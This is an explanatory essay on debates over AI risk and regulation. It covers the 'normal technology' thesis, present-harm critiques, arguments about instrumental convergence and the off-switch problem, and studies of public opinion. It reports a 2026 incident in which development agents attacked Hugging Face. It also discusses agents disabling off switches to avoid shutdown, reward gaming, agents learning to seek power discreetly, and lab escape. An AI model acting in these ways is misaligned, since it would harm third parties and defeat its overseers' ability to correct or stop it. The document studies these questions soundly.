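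The thesis that AI is a normal technology is hard to test. The AI as Normal Technology guide says that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change readers' minds about it, and accepts that many people find it almost tautological. Rapid adoption in work where mistakes have serious consequences would, however, count against it, and Narayanan and Kapoor named the speed of adoption as something to watch.

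### Controls outside the model

Much safety research is about alignment, which means training models to behave as intended. Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust alignment as the main defence against misuse, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a friendly, persuasive email to an accountant. A marketing company might ask for the same email. The request is fraudulent only because the criminal plans to steal the accountant's password, which he has no reason to mention. Blocking all such requests would also block honest customers. So in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they recommend putting the defences where the email arrives, in spam filters, browsers that block fake websites, and training for staff.

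They apply similar thinking to AI systems that might misbehave. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it, and they want to stop capability from turning into power. A bank could let an agent prepare payments but not send them, cut it off automatically if it prepares too many in a minute, and make sure staff can reverse whatever it did. Engineers have used such measures for decades, including what security specialists call "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access it needs.

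For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. The main alternative is to restrict access to powerful models, for example by licensing a few developers or banning the release of models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor think such drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, partly because the measures would concentrate power. They would rather not have one agent run nearly every phone and laptop, because a single fault could then destroy data on a catastrophic scale.

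Narayanan and Kapoor favour stronger regulation than Thierer or Sacks does. American meatpackers and steamboat companies once competed by neglecting safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor credit regulation with stopping this by making companies pay for the harm they caused. They think the threat of losing a licence helped with self-driving cars too. Cruise, which was more aggressive than its rival Waymo, fell behind partly because it lost its licence. They concede that regulation has worked less well for social media. People usually know whom to blame for a car crash, but researchers still argue about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act.

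### What they changed after the summer of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face was awkward for this thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their 2025 guide that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But OpenAI was still developing the agents that attacked Hugging Face and hadn't deployed them.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded on 14 September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had given too little weight to how uneven AI's abilities are, and so had underestimated how quickly it could get better at hacking.

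Their view of control changed the most. A year earlier they had written that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Now they say it isn't a solved problem. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that more capable agents will require new research, better tools, and companies organised to use them. They still expect companies to do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment.

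Kapoor and Narayanan kept the framework itself. They think the incidents support their continuity hypothesis, roughly the idea that AI's effects build up gradually enough for people to notice and respond. The agents' misbehavior drew wide publicity and a fierce public reaction while they were far from able to do serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. That is encouraging, but the evidence covers only the agents that someone caught, and would miss any that hid their tracks well.

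They want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how these companies run themselves, and present this as a key way to "pace the frontier", borrowing Amodei's phrase. They have moved closer to him on the need for action, but not on superintelligence, which in 2025 they still considered incoherent or impossible.

### Agents that nobody adopted

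The diffusion argument rests on the assumption that AI changes the world when people choose to use it, but Hugging Face never chose to use OpenAI's agents. An agent on an open network can harm a company whose staff have never used AI, long before society adopts agents for anything important. Criminals can also adopt new tools quickly, since they don't have to redesign a factory or wait for regulators. Obsolete's *Will AI Break the Internet?* reports that apparent amateurs have recently used AI to hack more than 100 companies, for as little as $50 each.

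History may also be a poor guide to a technology that can alter itself. The journalist Derek Thompson says cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". In Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, Brianna Rosen, who runs Oxford University's programme on cyber technology policy, rejects comparisons with the Industrial Revolution because of AI's speed and scale.

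Open networks also make a runaway agent harder to switch off. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, points out in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that even after harm is traced to an agent, someone still has to find its hardware and have the power to force a shutdown. The United States has no practical way to do that in some foreign data centres.

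Kapoor and Narayanan accept that cyberattacks are unusual in that agents can carry them out alone, and that better agents could plausibly give attackers an advantage over defenders. But they don't accept the rest of this objection, that a rogue agent is automatically a catastrophe. They want people to identify specific risks, such as biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. By that reasoning, an agent loose on the internet still couldn't start a plague without a laboratory, materials and probably human help. This answer works if the list of exceptions stays short and someone spots each one in time, but they have just admitted that they spotted hacking late.

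### The people AI already harms

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly against drastic laws to prevent catastrophe. A review on Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend one another's work, points out that their argument doesn't apply to laws against harms AI does now, such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. Gebru and Bender put these harms first. Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google in a dispute over a research paper she wrote with Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others.

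Much of the evidence for regulating AI as an ordinary technology comes from modest systems. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. One was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he did not commit, because a face recognition program had matched his driving licence photo to a security video. Labour is another concern, since *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse to make ChatGPT safer.

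A compute threshold applies legal rules to a model only if training it took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, so it would miss the program that misidentified Williams. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is, and that many cases involve systems built for a single purpose. That is a good reason not to regulate only the largest models. But past harm is limited evidence about agents that didn't exist when most of it occurred.

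In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues responded that same month. They called it dangerous to be distracted by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" while companies exploited workers, took people's data, flooded the world with synthetic media and concentrated power in a few hands. This is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms AI causes now. They also objected to describing software as a powerful mind, because that description makes the software seem responsible for what its builders did.

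*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the charges each side makes against the other. Critics of existential-risk research complain that it diverts money and attention, and recruits students for the companies doing the harm. Some suggest that wealthy people worry about extinction because it is the only AI disaster likely to affect them. Researchers on catastrophic risk dispute that they have more money than their critics. They also say their critics use insults instead of arguments, and fear that fixing today's algorithms would be futile if uncontrollable AI were ignored.

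Bristow and colleagues also find that the two sides agree on a good deal. Both think technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies. That doesn't fit well with the idea that each side's gain is the other's loss, although only experiments can show whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about discrimination.

The present-harm scholars add that doom stories help the firms that tell them, because an executive who warns that his product might destroy humanity is also telling investors that it is extremely powerful. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats the seller's exaggerations. Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear to get favourable rules, but on this theory the fear helps the company even if no rule passes. The theory is worse at explaining warnings that set a firm back, as when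 Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks.

### How each story narrows the options

Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three influential texts: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), from people who fear extinction; Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from people who want to accelerate AI; and DAIR's research philosophy, from critics of AI's present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future each text describes, whose interests and values it puts first, what it expects of science, and how much it says people can still change.

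They found that all three stories treat the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy each story's authors propose. Readers who accept one of these stories will therefore tend to overlook policies that don't fit it.

| Text | Expected future | Remedy | Policies that drop out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligent AI wipes out humanity | A global "off switch" and an international halt or strict limits | Gradual rules for particular uses |
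| Andreessen | Markets and technology bring abundance | Fewer obstacles to building | Almost any public oversight |
| DAIR | AI entrenches existing inequality | Community control of research, and refusal to build harmful systems | Small reforms through existing institutions |

Andreessen also associates critics of technology with Frankenstein and the Terminator. That lets him dismiss people worried about inequality along with people worried about extinction, without answering either group.

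One text is weak evidence about a whole movement, and DAIR's text is mainly about how to do research. Gebru and her colleagues asked for ordinary legislation in 2023, when they called for companies to disclose their training data. Oldenburg and Papyshev also acknowledge that they can't show how such stories reach policymakers. They recommend cataloguing the harm AI does, compensating victims, and testing policies on a small scale before expanding them. They recognise the obvious objection that a society might not survive its first catastrophic mistake, but they don't resolve it.

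### What each group would do about a cyberattack

Obsolete describes an attack in which hackers took over the temperature controls in hundreds of French shops. Tons of food spoiled, several freezers caught fire, and similar attacks followed in six more countries. Neither group has drafted a law for a case in which a criminal uses an AI agent to carry out such an attack, but their arguments suggest what they would put in one.

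Narayanan and Kapoor would probably start by regulating the freezers. Manufacturers would have to give controllers secure passwords, update them regularly, and fit a mechanical cut-out that no software could override. These rules would help whether the attacker was a person, a criminal's AI agent or an agent that had escaped from a laboratory. Laboratories would also have to meet standards for isolating and monitoring their agents, and pay for the damage if one escaped and caused harm.

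Some security specialists would support much of this. Martin (2026), in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, asks AI companies to stop making demands of everyone else and propose a realistic framework for legal accountability when agents act online. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security at Meta, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew its agents could escape and failed to take basic measures. He also argues that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. Obsolete answers that AI now finds flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

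Gebru and Bender would more likely begin with the shopkeepers and their staff. A law in their spirit would make the developer disclose how it built and trained the model, and make it liable for what its product did. Victims could then claim compensation without first working out how a secret system functions. Gebru and Bender would be suspicious of any plan for AI companies to read everyone's conversations for signs of hacking, because that would mean more surveillance by firms that already have too much power. Narayanan and Kapoor, who count monitoring among their main tools, would have to decide how much of this surveillance they could accept.

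Neither law would depend on how much computing power was used to train the model, and neither would stop a laboratory from training a more dangerous one. Obsolete calls for a freeze on frontier development for that reason. Liability also fails if the criminal runs a downloaded model on his own computer, because the victims may never find him and he probably couldn't pay if they did. The cut-out would still protect the freezer, provided the shop had replaced its old one.

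## The case that catastrophic risk does not depend on science fiction

A law that restricts the training of powerful models, and not only their use, needs some reason to think that training can go dangerously wrong. The people who offer such a reason are often the quickest to reject comparisons to *The Terminator*. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, told the journalist Danny Fortson that he won't give an interview until the newspaper agrees not to illustrate it with a Terminator. Fortson noticed the irony, since Russell was behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which swarms of tiny armed drones hunt down student protesters and politicians.

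Russell objects that the film misidentifies the danger. He worries about a machine that becomes extremely good at achieving something other than what people want. He called Hollywood's theory of spontaneously evil machine consciousness "just silly" in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). A route planner that minimises only distance will send a lorry towards a low bridge if that is the shortest route, without any malice, and a better planner with the same objective will get it there sooner.

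### Why a story is not a forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone. In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complained that people usually responded to the subject by naming a film. He thought this was a mistake even when nobody believed the film was true.

Storytellers have to entertain. Yudkowsky cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who noted that nobody makes films that simply end with humanity suddenly going extinct. Bostrom thought such an extinction might be much more probable than heroes beating an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch.

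A storyteller also has to commit to specific details, while a forecaster can give one outcome 30%, another 20%, and admit to knowing nothing about the rest. Each detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. If a plot needs five independent developments, each with an even chance of happening, the whole plot has about a 3% chance. People then remember it under a single name, such as "Skynet", and judge it as though it were one idea.

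Yudkowsky argues that most of the work in forecasting is finding a possibility that deserves attention at all. He measures evidence in bits, each of which roughly halves the possibilities still open, so 20 bits would single out one possibility from about a million. Someone who starts with the yes-or-no question of whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that work.

He also thought people treat films as if they were history. They point out that building a very smart AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as they might point out what happened the last time a country invaded Russia. This is another example of the availability heuristic.

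The same rule applies to the people giving the warnings. An AI takeover scenario such as *AI 2027* also describes one possible future with many specific details. It deserves belief only to the extent that it gives independent reasons for each step.

Some people who fear AI would rather keep the comparison to *The Terminator*. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a blogger called skluug, who disclaims any expertise, argues that the experts have misremembered the plot. Skynet attacks because people might destroy it, and it shows no sign of hating them. If so, the film gets the motive right, and advocates who mock it are mocking a fair account of their own theory. The blogger also thinks that denying the resemblance backfires, because people who are told that the danger is nothing like the film, and then that machines may kill everyone, will reasonably feel misled.

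The blogger is right about Skynet's motive, and Russell's complaint about evil machines fits other films better than this one. But a screenwriter can guess well without giving anyone a reason to expect real systems to behave that way. That takes an argument, which in outline has four premises:

1. Developers will build capable agents that pursue goals.
2. Training will not reliably give those agents the goals their developers intend.
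3. Agents with unintended goals will often have reasons to avoid correction and to gain power.
4. Sufficiently capable agents will be hard to stop.

If all four are true, people could permanently lose control of their future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a fuller version of this argument, which David Thorstad criticizes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Carlsmith's version includes separate steps for the claims that the loss of power would reach all of humanity and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

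### Agents that pursue goals

In this argument, a system pursues a goal if it keeps choosing steps that lead to some result and finds other steps when something gets in the way. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a language model is not much of an agent by itself. Developers can make it part of one by building a program around it that supplies an objective, has the model write a plan, carries out the plan and reports the results back to the model. They have a commercial reason to, because the resulting agent can do work they would otherwise pay people for.

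Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asks why an intelligent machine should need desires. It might play chess, manage someone's money or direct air traffic without wanting anything. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, made a related point in a 2019 argument with Russell on Facebook. He said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, since developers trained each one in advance and it then did its task.

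That was a fair description in 2019, but companies now sell agents, and a swarm of them has attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. This premise therefore now needs the least defence of the four. Gallow's question still matters for design, because a careful company could build a system that only answers questions. But its competitors would have to resist building agents, which are more useful.

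### Goals that nobody wrote

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, but Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, describe modern AIs as "grown, not crafted" in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's *Resources for Chapter 2* explains why they think AI isn't "just another machine". A large model consists of billions of numbers, which training repeatedly adjusts to make the model's output score better. Developers choose how to score the output, but they never write a goal into the model, and they have no reliable way to identify one from the numbers afterwards.

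Training an agent to maximize a score can go wrong in two ways, both of which Thorstad describes even though he is a critic of the case for catastrophic risk. Sometimes the score leaves something out. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. At other times the score is right but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. An agent trained on a game of opening chests with keys learned to seek the keys themselves, so when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

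Thorstad objects that the degree of misalignment matters. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. A catastrophe requires a system that gives almost no weight to human disempowerment, and he sees nothing close to that in agents that hoard keys. Many of the examples come from very simple programs, whereas language models know a great deal about morality. Using a scenario from Russell, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

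This is good evidence that the model can identify the right answer, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do during a real task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Richard Ngo and colleagues, 2022) explains why punishing bad behaviour may not remove it. Gaining power often helps with a task, so it often earns reward. If developers penalise only the cases they notice, they may train the agent to seek power discreetly. Thorstad himself accepts that a system with the goal of disempowering people would be unlikely to announce it.

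MIRI defends a much stronger version of the premise in *The problem* (2025), claiming that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. That may be true, but developers don't pick goals at random. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

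A better argument for MIRI's side is that many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training, so developers can't tell from that behaviour which goal a system has. This leaves the danger uncertain and falls well short of showing that disaster is the normal result.

### The coffee robot and its off switch

Instrumental convergence would explain why such an agent resists correction whatever its goal. Russell's standard example is a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. Suppose it scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it can first disable the switch without penalty, its expected score is 1. A robot that only maximises its score will therefore disable the switch, and it would do the same if its job were to post a letter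 or water a plant.

The best-known objection partly misses the point, because this robot was never given a wish to live. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two evolved together in primates. AI, they argued, has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and LeCun and Zador suspected that testosterone has more to do with dominance than intelligence does. All of this could be true and the robot would still disable its off switch, because it can't get the coffee once it has been switched off.

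When Russell put this to him on Facebook, LeCun gave a stronger reply, that designers would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine such a goal with no safeguards. He compared it to building cars without brakes. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If designers subtract 0.5 from the robot's score for touching the switch, the robot scores 0.5 by disabling it and 0.9 by leaving it alone, so it leaves the switch alone.

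But the designers had to think of the switch, and a robot with that penalty might still lock the kitchen door so that nobody could reach the switch. Russell answered that clever people do put the wrong objective into powerful systems. Facebook, where LeCun worked, had built its platform to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective. Their underlying disagreement was about whether designers will always notice a wrong objective in time, and whether the system will prevent them from changing it.

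Russell proposes instead to build machines that aim to satisfy human values but are uncertain what those values are. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot's owner in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth it is harmful and worth −5, perhaps because a doctor has forbidden it. The robot can't tell which case it is in, but the owner can, and will switch the robot off if the coffee would do harm. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 with a working switch and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 with the switch disabled, so the robot has a reason to keep the switch working.

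The result depends on the owner pressing the switch at the right times and the robot staying uncertain. Russell admits that people are often irrational and that their values conflict. According to Air Mail's *The View from Here*, he has been calling for a change of approach since the 1990s, but few people in the field have listened.

### What philosophers make of convergence

The coffee robot shows that a harmless goal can give an agent a reason to resist shutdown, but not that most agents would try to take over the world. Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse: power may be useful for many goals, agents may pursue it, and they may pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the last supports the argument for catastrophe. Money is useful to Thorstad, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other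 people's welfare, fairness and the law.

The outcome in that example depends entirely on his scruples. An AI agent would share them only if its training had instilled them, so the bank example offers little reassurance to anyone who doubts the second premise.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to formalize convergence mathematically. They defined an agent's power, roughly, as how well it could expect to do from its current position across many possible goals, and proved that positions with more options tend to have more power. In a simplified example, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among nine others. If we know nothing about its preferences and assign its values to the ten outcomes at random, its favourite will require staying on nine times out of ten.

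Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same counting implies that most agents will choose to go there, which gives developers an easy way to make them safe. If an intelligent agent would instead treat all the ways of counting sheep as much the same, then the number of options was a poor guide to its behaviour in the original argument too. He adds that shuffling an agent's values doesn't show which values its training is likely to produce.

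Gallow grants much of what people worried about superintelligence assume, but finds little support for their conclusion. He assumes that a superintelligence has randomly selected desires and asks what it would tend to choose. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its existing desires, and keep more choices open for later, but would have no general tendency to seek survival or resources. An agent whose only aim is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk. That seems right, although the agent would still gain by stopping anyone who was about to switch it off, provided it could do so quickly.

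Even the tendency to preserve goals is disputed. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. If they are right, a perfectly rational agent might not object to being retrained.

Tarsney comes closest to rescuing the thesis. He concludes that the idea that power is useful for most final goals is partly true, but that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. His main exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, whose behaviour is easier to predict. So the theory is less useful for predicting the behaviour of existing agents than of ones that nobody has built or can safely test.

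### Stopping a capable agent

Russell often compares our position with that of gorillas. NZ Herald quotes him summing up the comparison as "Intelligence is power. Power is control." Humans and gorillas share an ancestor, but humans became much more intelligent and endangered gorillas without hating them.

LeCun thinks this overrates intelligence. He argued in 2019 that even a brilliant machine would be a physical object that people could attack, and that a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. He also expected a second machine, built solely to neutralise the first, to win if it had similar computing resources. Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between capability and power supports a similar conclusion.

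Russell replies that anyone who says "just switch it off" is assuming that a superintelligent machine is too stupid to have thought of that. He also distrusts a sealed-off machine that only answers questions, because nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure even against ordinary people. The difficulty with LeCun's guard machine is that developers would first have to train it to have the right goals. Still, Russell's reply depends mostly on the machine being superintelligent. Limits on access and a watchful staff could make a great difference against an agent that is merely very good at hacking.

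Bengio, who took part in the same exchange, suggested that the two sides might simply tolerate different amounts of risk. He wrote that LeCun and Zador seemed content with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, but that Russell did not accept those odds when the stakes were existential. Bengio also worried that one foolish or greedy person might release a dangerous system even if everyone else had adopted safeguards.

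Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it would confer, including easier access to dangerous technologies. That danger doesn't require a disobedient machine. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. LeCun and Zador come close to illustrating his point, because they expected robots to stay under human command even in the worst case they described, a third world war with armies of superintelligent robots.

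### From the argument to a policy

The most famous statement of the concern is a single sentence containing almost no policy. Published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, it declares that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, who had just left Google, Bengio, Russell, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatories. No leaders from Meta had signed.

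DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the statement's preamble, which explains that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement should "open up discussion". It did that well, partly because it was so short that an executive who wanted to build frontier models and a professor who wanted to restrain him could both sign it. The signatures show that the fear was common among people who understood the technology, which counts against the charge of ignorance, but the signatories may have had different arguments in mind and may not have accepted the same law.

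They want very different things. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for guardrails, new institutions and international cooperation. Amodei wants disclosure, testing and limits on speed, but no pause. MIRI wants governments to halt development. Thorstad, who doubts the premises, asks for a case for existential risk that is as strong as the policy interest it now attracts.

People who accept all four premises can still disagree about a halt. Some might oppose it because they expect tests to catch most bad goals before they do damage, or because they think an authoritarian government would carry on alone. Others might support it because they expect a capable enough agent to recognise the tests and pass them. A sceptic who gives the whole argument little weight could reasonably vote for disclosure, since it imposes little burden and might show that he was right.

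## Whether films and warnings change what the public wants

The argument that fear drives regulation holds only if vivid stories make ordinary people want rules. Researchers can test parts of this by showing people a story, or reminding them of one, and seeing whether their answers change. Some of the earliest tests were about weapons.

### Killer robots by another name

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents say the phrase is a scare tactic. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this in a 2013 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, which she reported on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half read questions about autonomous weapons in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots" and "killer robots". Most people opposed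 the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, and the wording made almost no difference. With only 500 people in each half, a gap of up to about six percentage points could be due to chance, so she could have missed a small effect.

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published a more ambitious version in 2018, which they summarised for Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and television series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half the sample answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered afterwards. If the availability heuristic were at work, those who had just been thinking about films should have been more hostile to the weapons. In the sample as a whole, they were no more hostile. The "killer robots" label made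 no difference either.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, and their opposition was even stronger if they had answered the film questions first. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

Someone who blames the films could still reply that any question about machines deciding whom to kill will remind people of the Terminator, however it is worded. Both halves of the sample would then have had the film in mind, so comparing them wouldn't reveal its influence. The experiment shows that one more reminder doesn't matter much to most people, but it can't tell us what they would have said if nobody had ever made such films.

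### Why fans might differ from everyone else

People who already distrust machines may be drawn to science fiction, so a link between watching it and distrust doesn't show that films cause the distrust. Suppose that 100 people distrust machines, 100 don't, and no film changes anyone's mind. Sixty of the distrustful people become science-fiction fans because they enjoy seeing their worries on screen, but only 30 of the others do. Then 60 of the 90 fans (67%) distrust machines, compared with 40 of the 110 other people (36%). A survey would show a strong link between films and distrust even though the films had no effect. Age, sex or an interest in technology could produce a similar pattern.

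The order of the questions is better evidence because Young and Carpenter controlled it. Reminding fans about the films seems to have made them more hostile. But that is an effect of the reminder, not of having watched the films, and it appeared in a small subgroup, where chance has more influence on the result.

The link between films and public attitudes doesn't always run in the same direction. A frightening film can also make a technology look exciting. Researchers have found that people who watch science fiction are more supportive of gene editing and therapeutic cloning, even though films rarely show such things going well.

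In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues used a national online panel to study how Americans' support for AI changed over time. People's use of technology news predicted these changes, but their science-fiction viewing did so only in combination with other factors.

### Headlines about extinction

News is easier to test than films, because researchers can control who sees it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and the second had equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Some people read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and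 misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, three or four would look true by luck even if all were false, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after the correction.

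| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms, if they occur | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

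So warnings change what people believe, at least for a few minutes. The change is modest, since a quarter of a point is only a sixteenth of the range of a five-point scale. The headlines also didn't make extinction people's main worry. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

The second experiment also included questions about support for AI governance, which matters most for the claim that fear creates demand for rules, but the article's main text doesn't report the answers. A person can move a quarter of a point towards believing in catastrophe without wanting a new law, or may already want one for other reasons.

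In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why superintelligent AI could kill everyone, then answered objections for about 35 minutes and took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 54 of them gave the same answer both times. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

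This is weak evidence about the general public. The audience had chosen to attend an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there was no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the study. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Still, the pattern is plausible. Newcomers changed their views most, so the first serious argument people hear about AI may matter more than later ones.

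### Whether one worry displaces another

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments mainly to test the distraction hypothesis. Their best evidence for it comes from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction expected present harms to matter less, by 0.42 points. That difference narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it disappeared in the third experiment, which had more people. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines even made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing present harms.

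That is good evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. If people had a fixed amount of worry, fearing extinction would leave them with less for discrimination, and that doesn't seem to happen. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was a little more cautious than the title, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

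But critics such as Gebru and Bender were also worried about institutions, which do have limited resources. If a legislative committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends eight on superintelligence, it has two left for wrongful arrests, even if every member cares about wrongful arrests as much as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Surveys of the public can't settle that, because it would require counting hearings, grants and staff.

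### What students in Budapest imagined

Surveys are better at showing how much people worry than where they get their ideas. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology. They interviewed half in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and the other half in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student really expected.

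Students readily described bad futures in which machines ruled people or humans fought robots while everything burned, and many named *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. About a third used a film as shorthand, expecting the interviewer to know the rest. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without being prompted. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

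Students found good futures harder to imagine. They hoped for better healthcare and less housework, and one compared the future to a robot vacuum cleaner. Hardly anyone could name a film that showed a good future. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap". It might cause trouble in politics, since people can more easily say what they want governments to prevent than what they want them to build.

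The students rarely took the films as forecasts. Six said science fiction was entirely unrealistic, two said it was highly realistic, and most thought it exaggerated real problems. They tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, which is too distant to make many people press for political action now. The second group, who had used ChatGPT, relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions.

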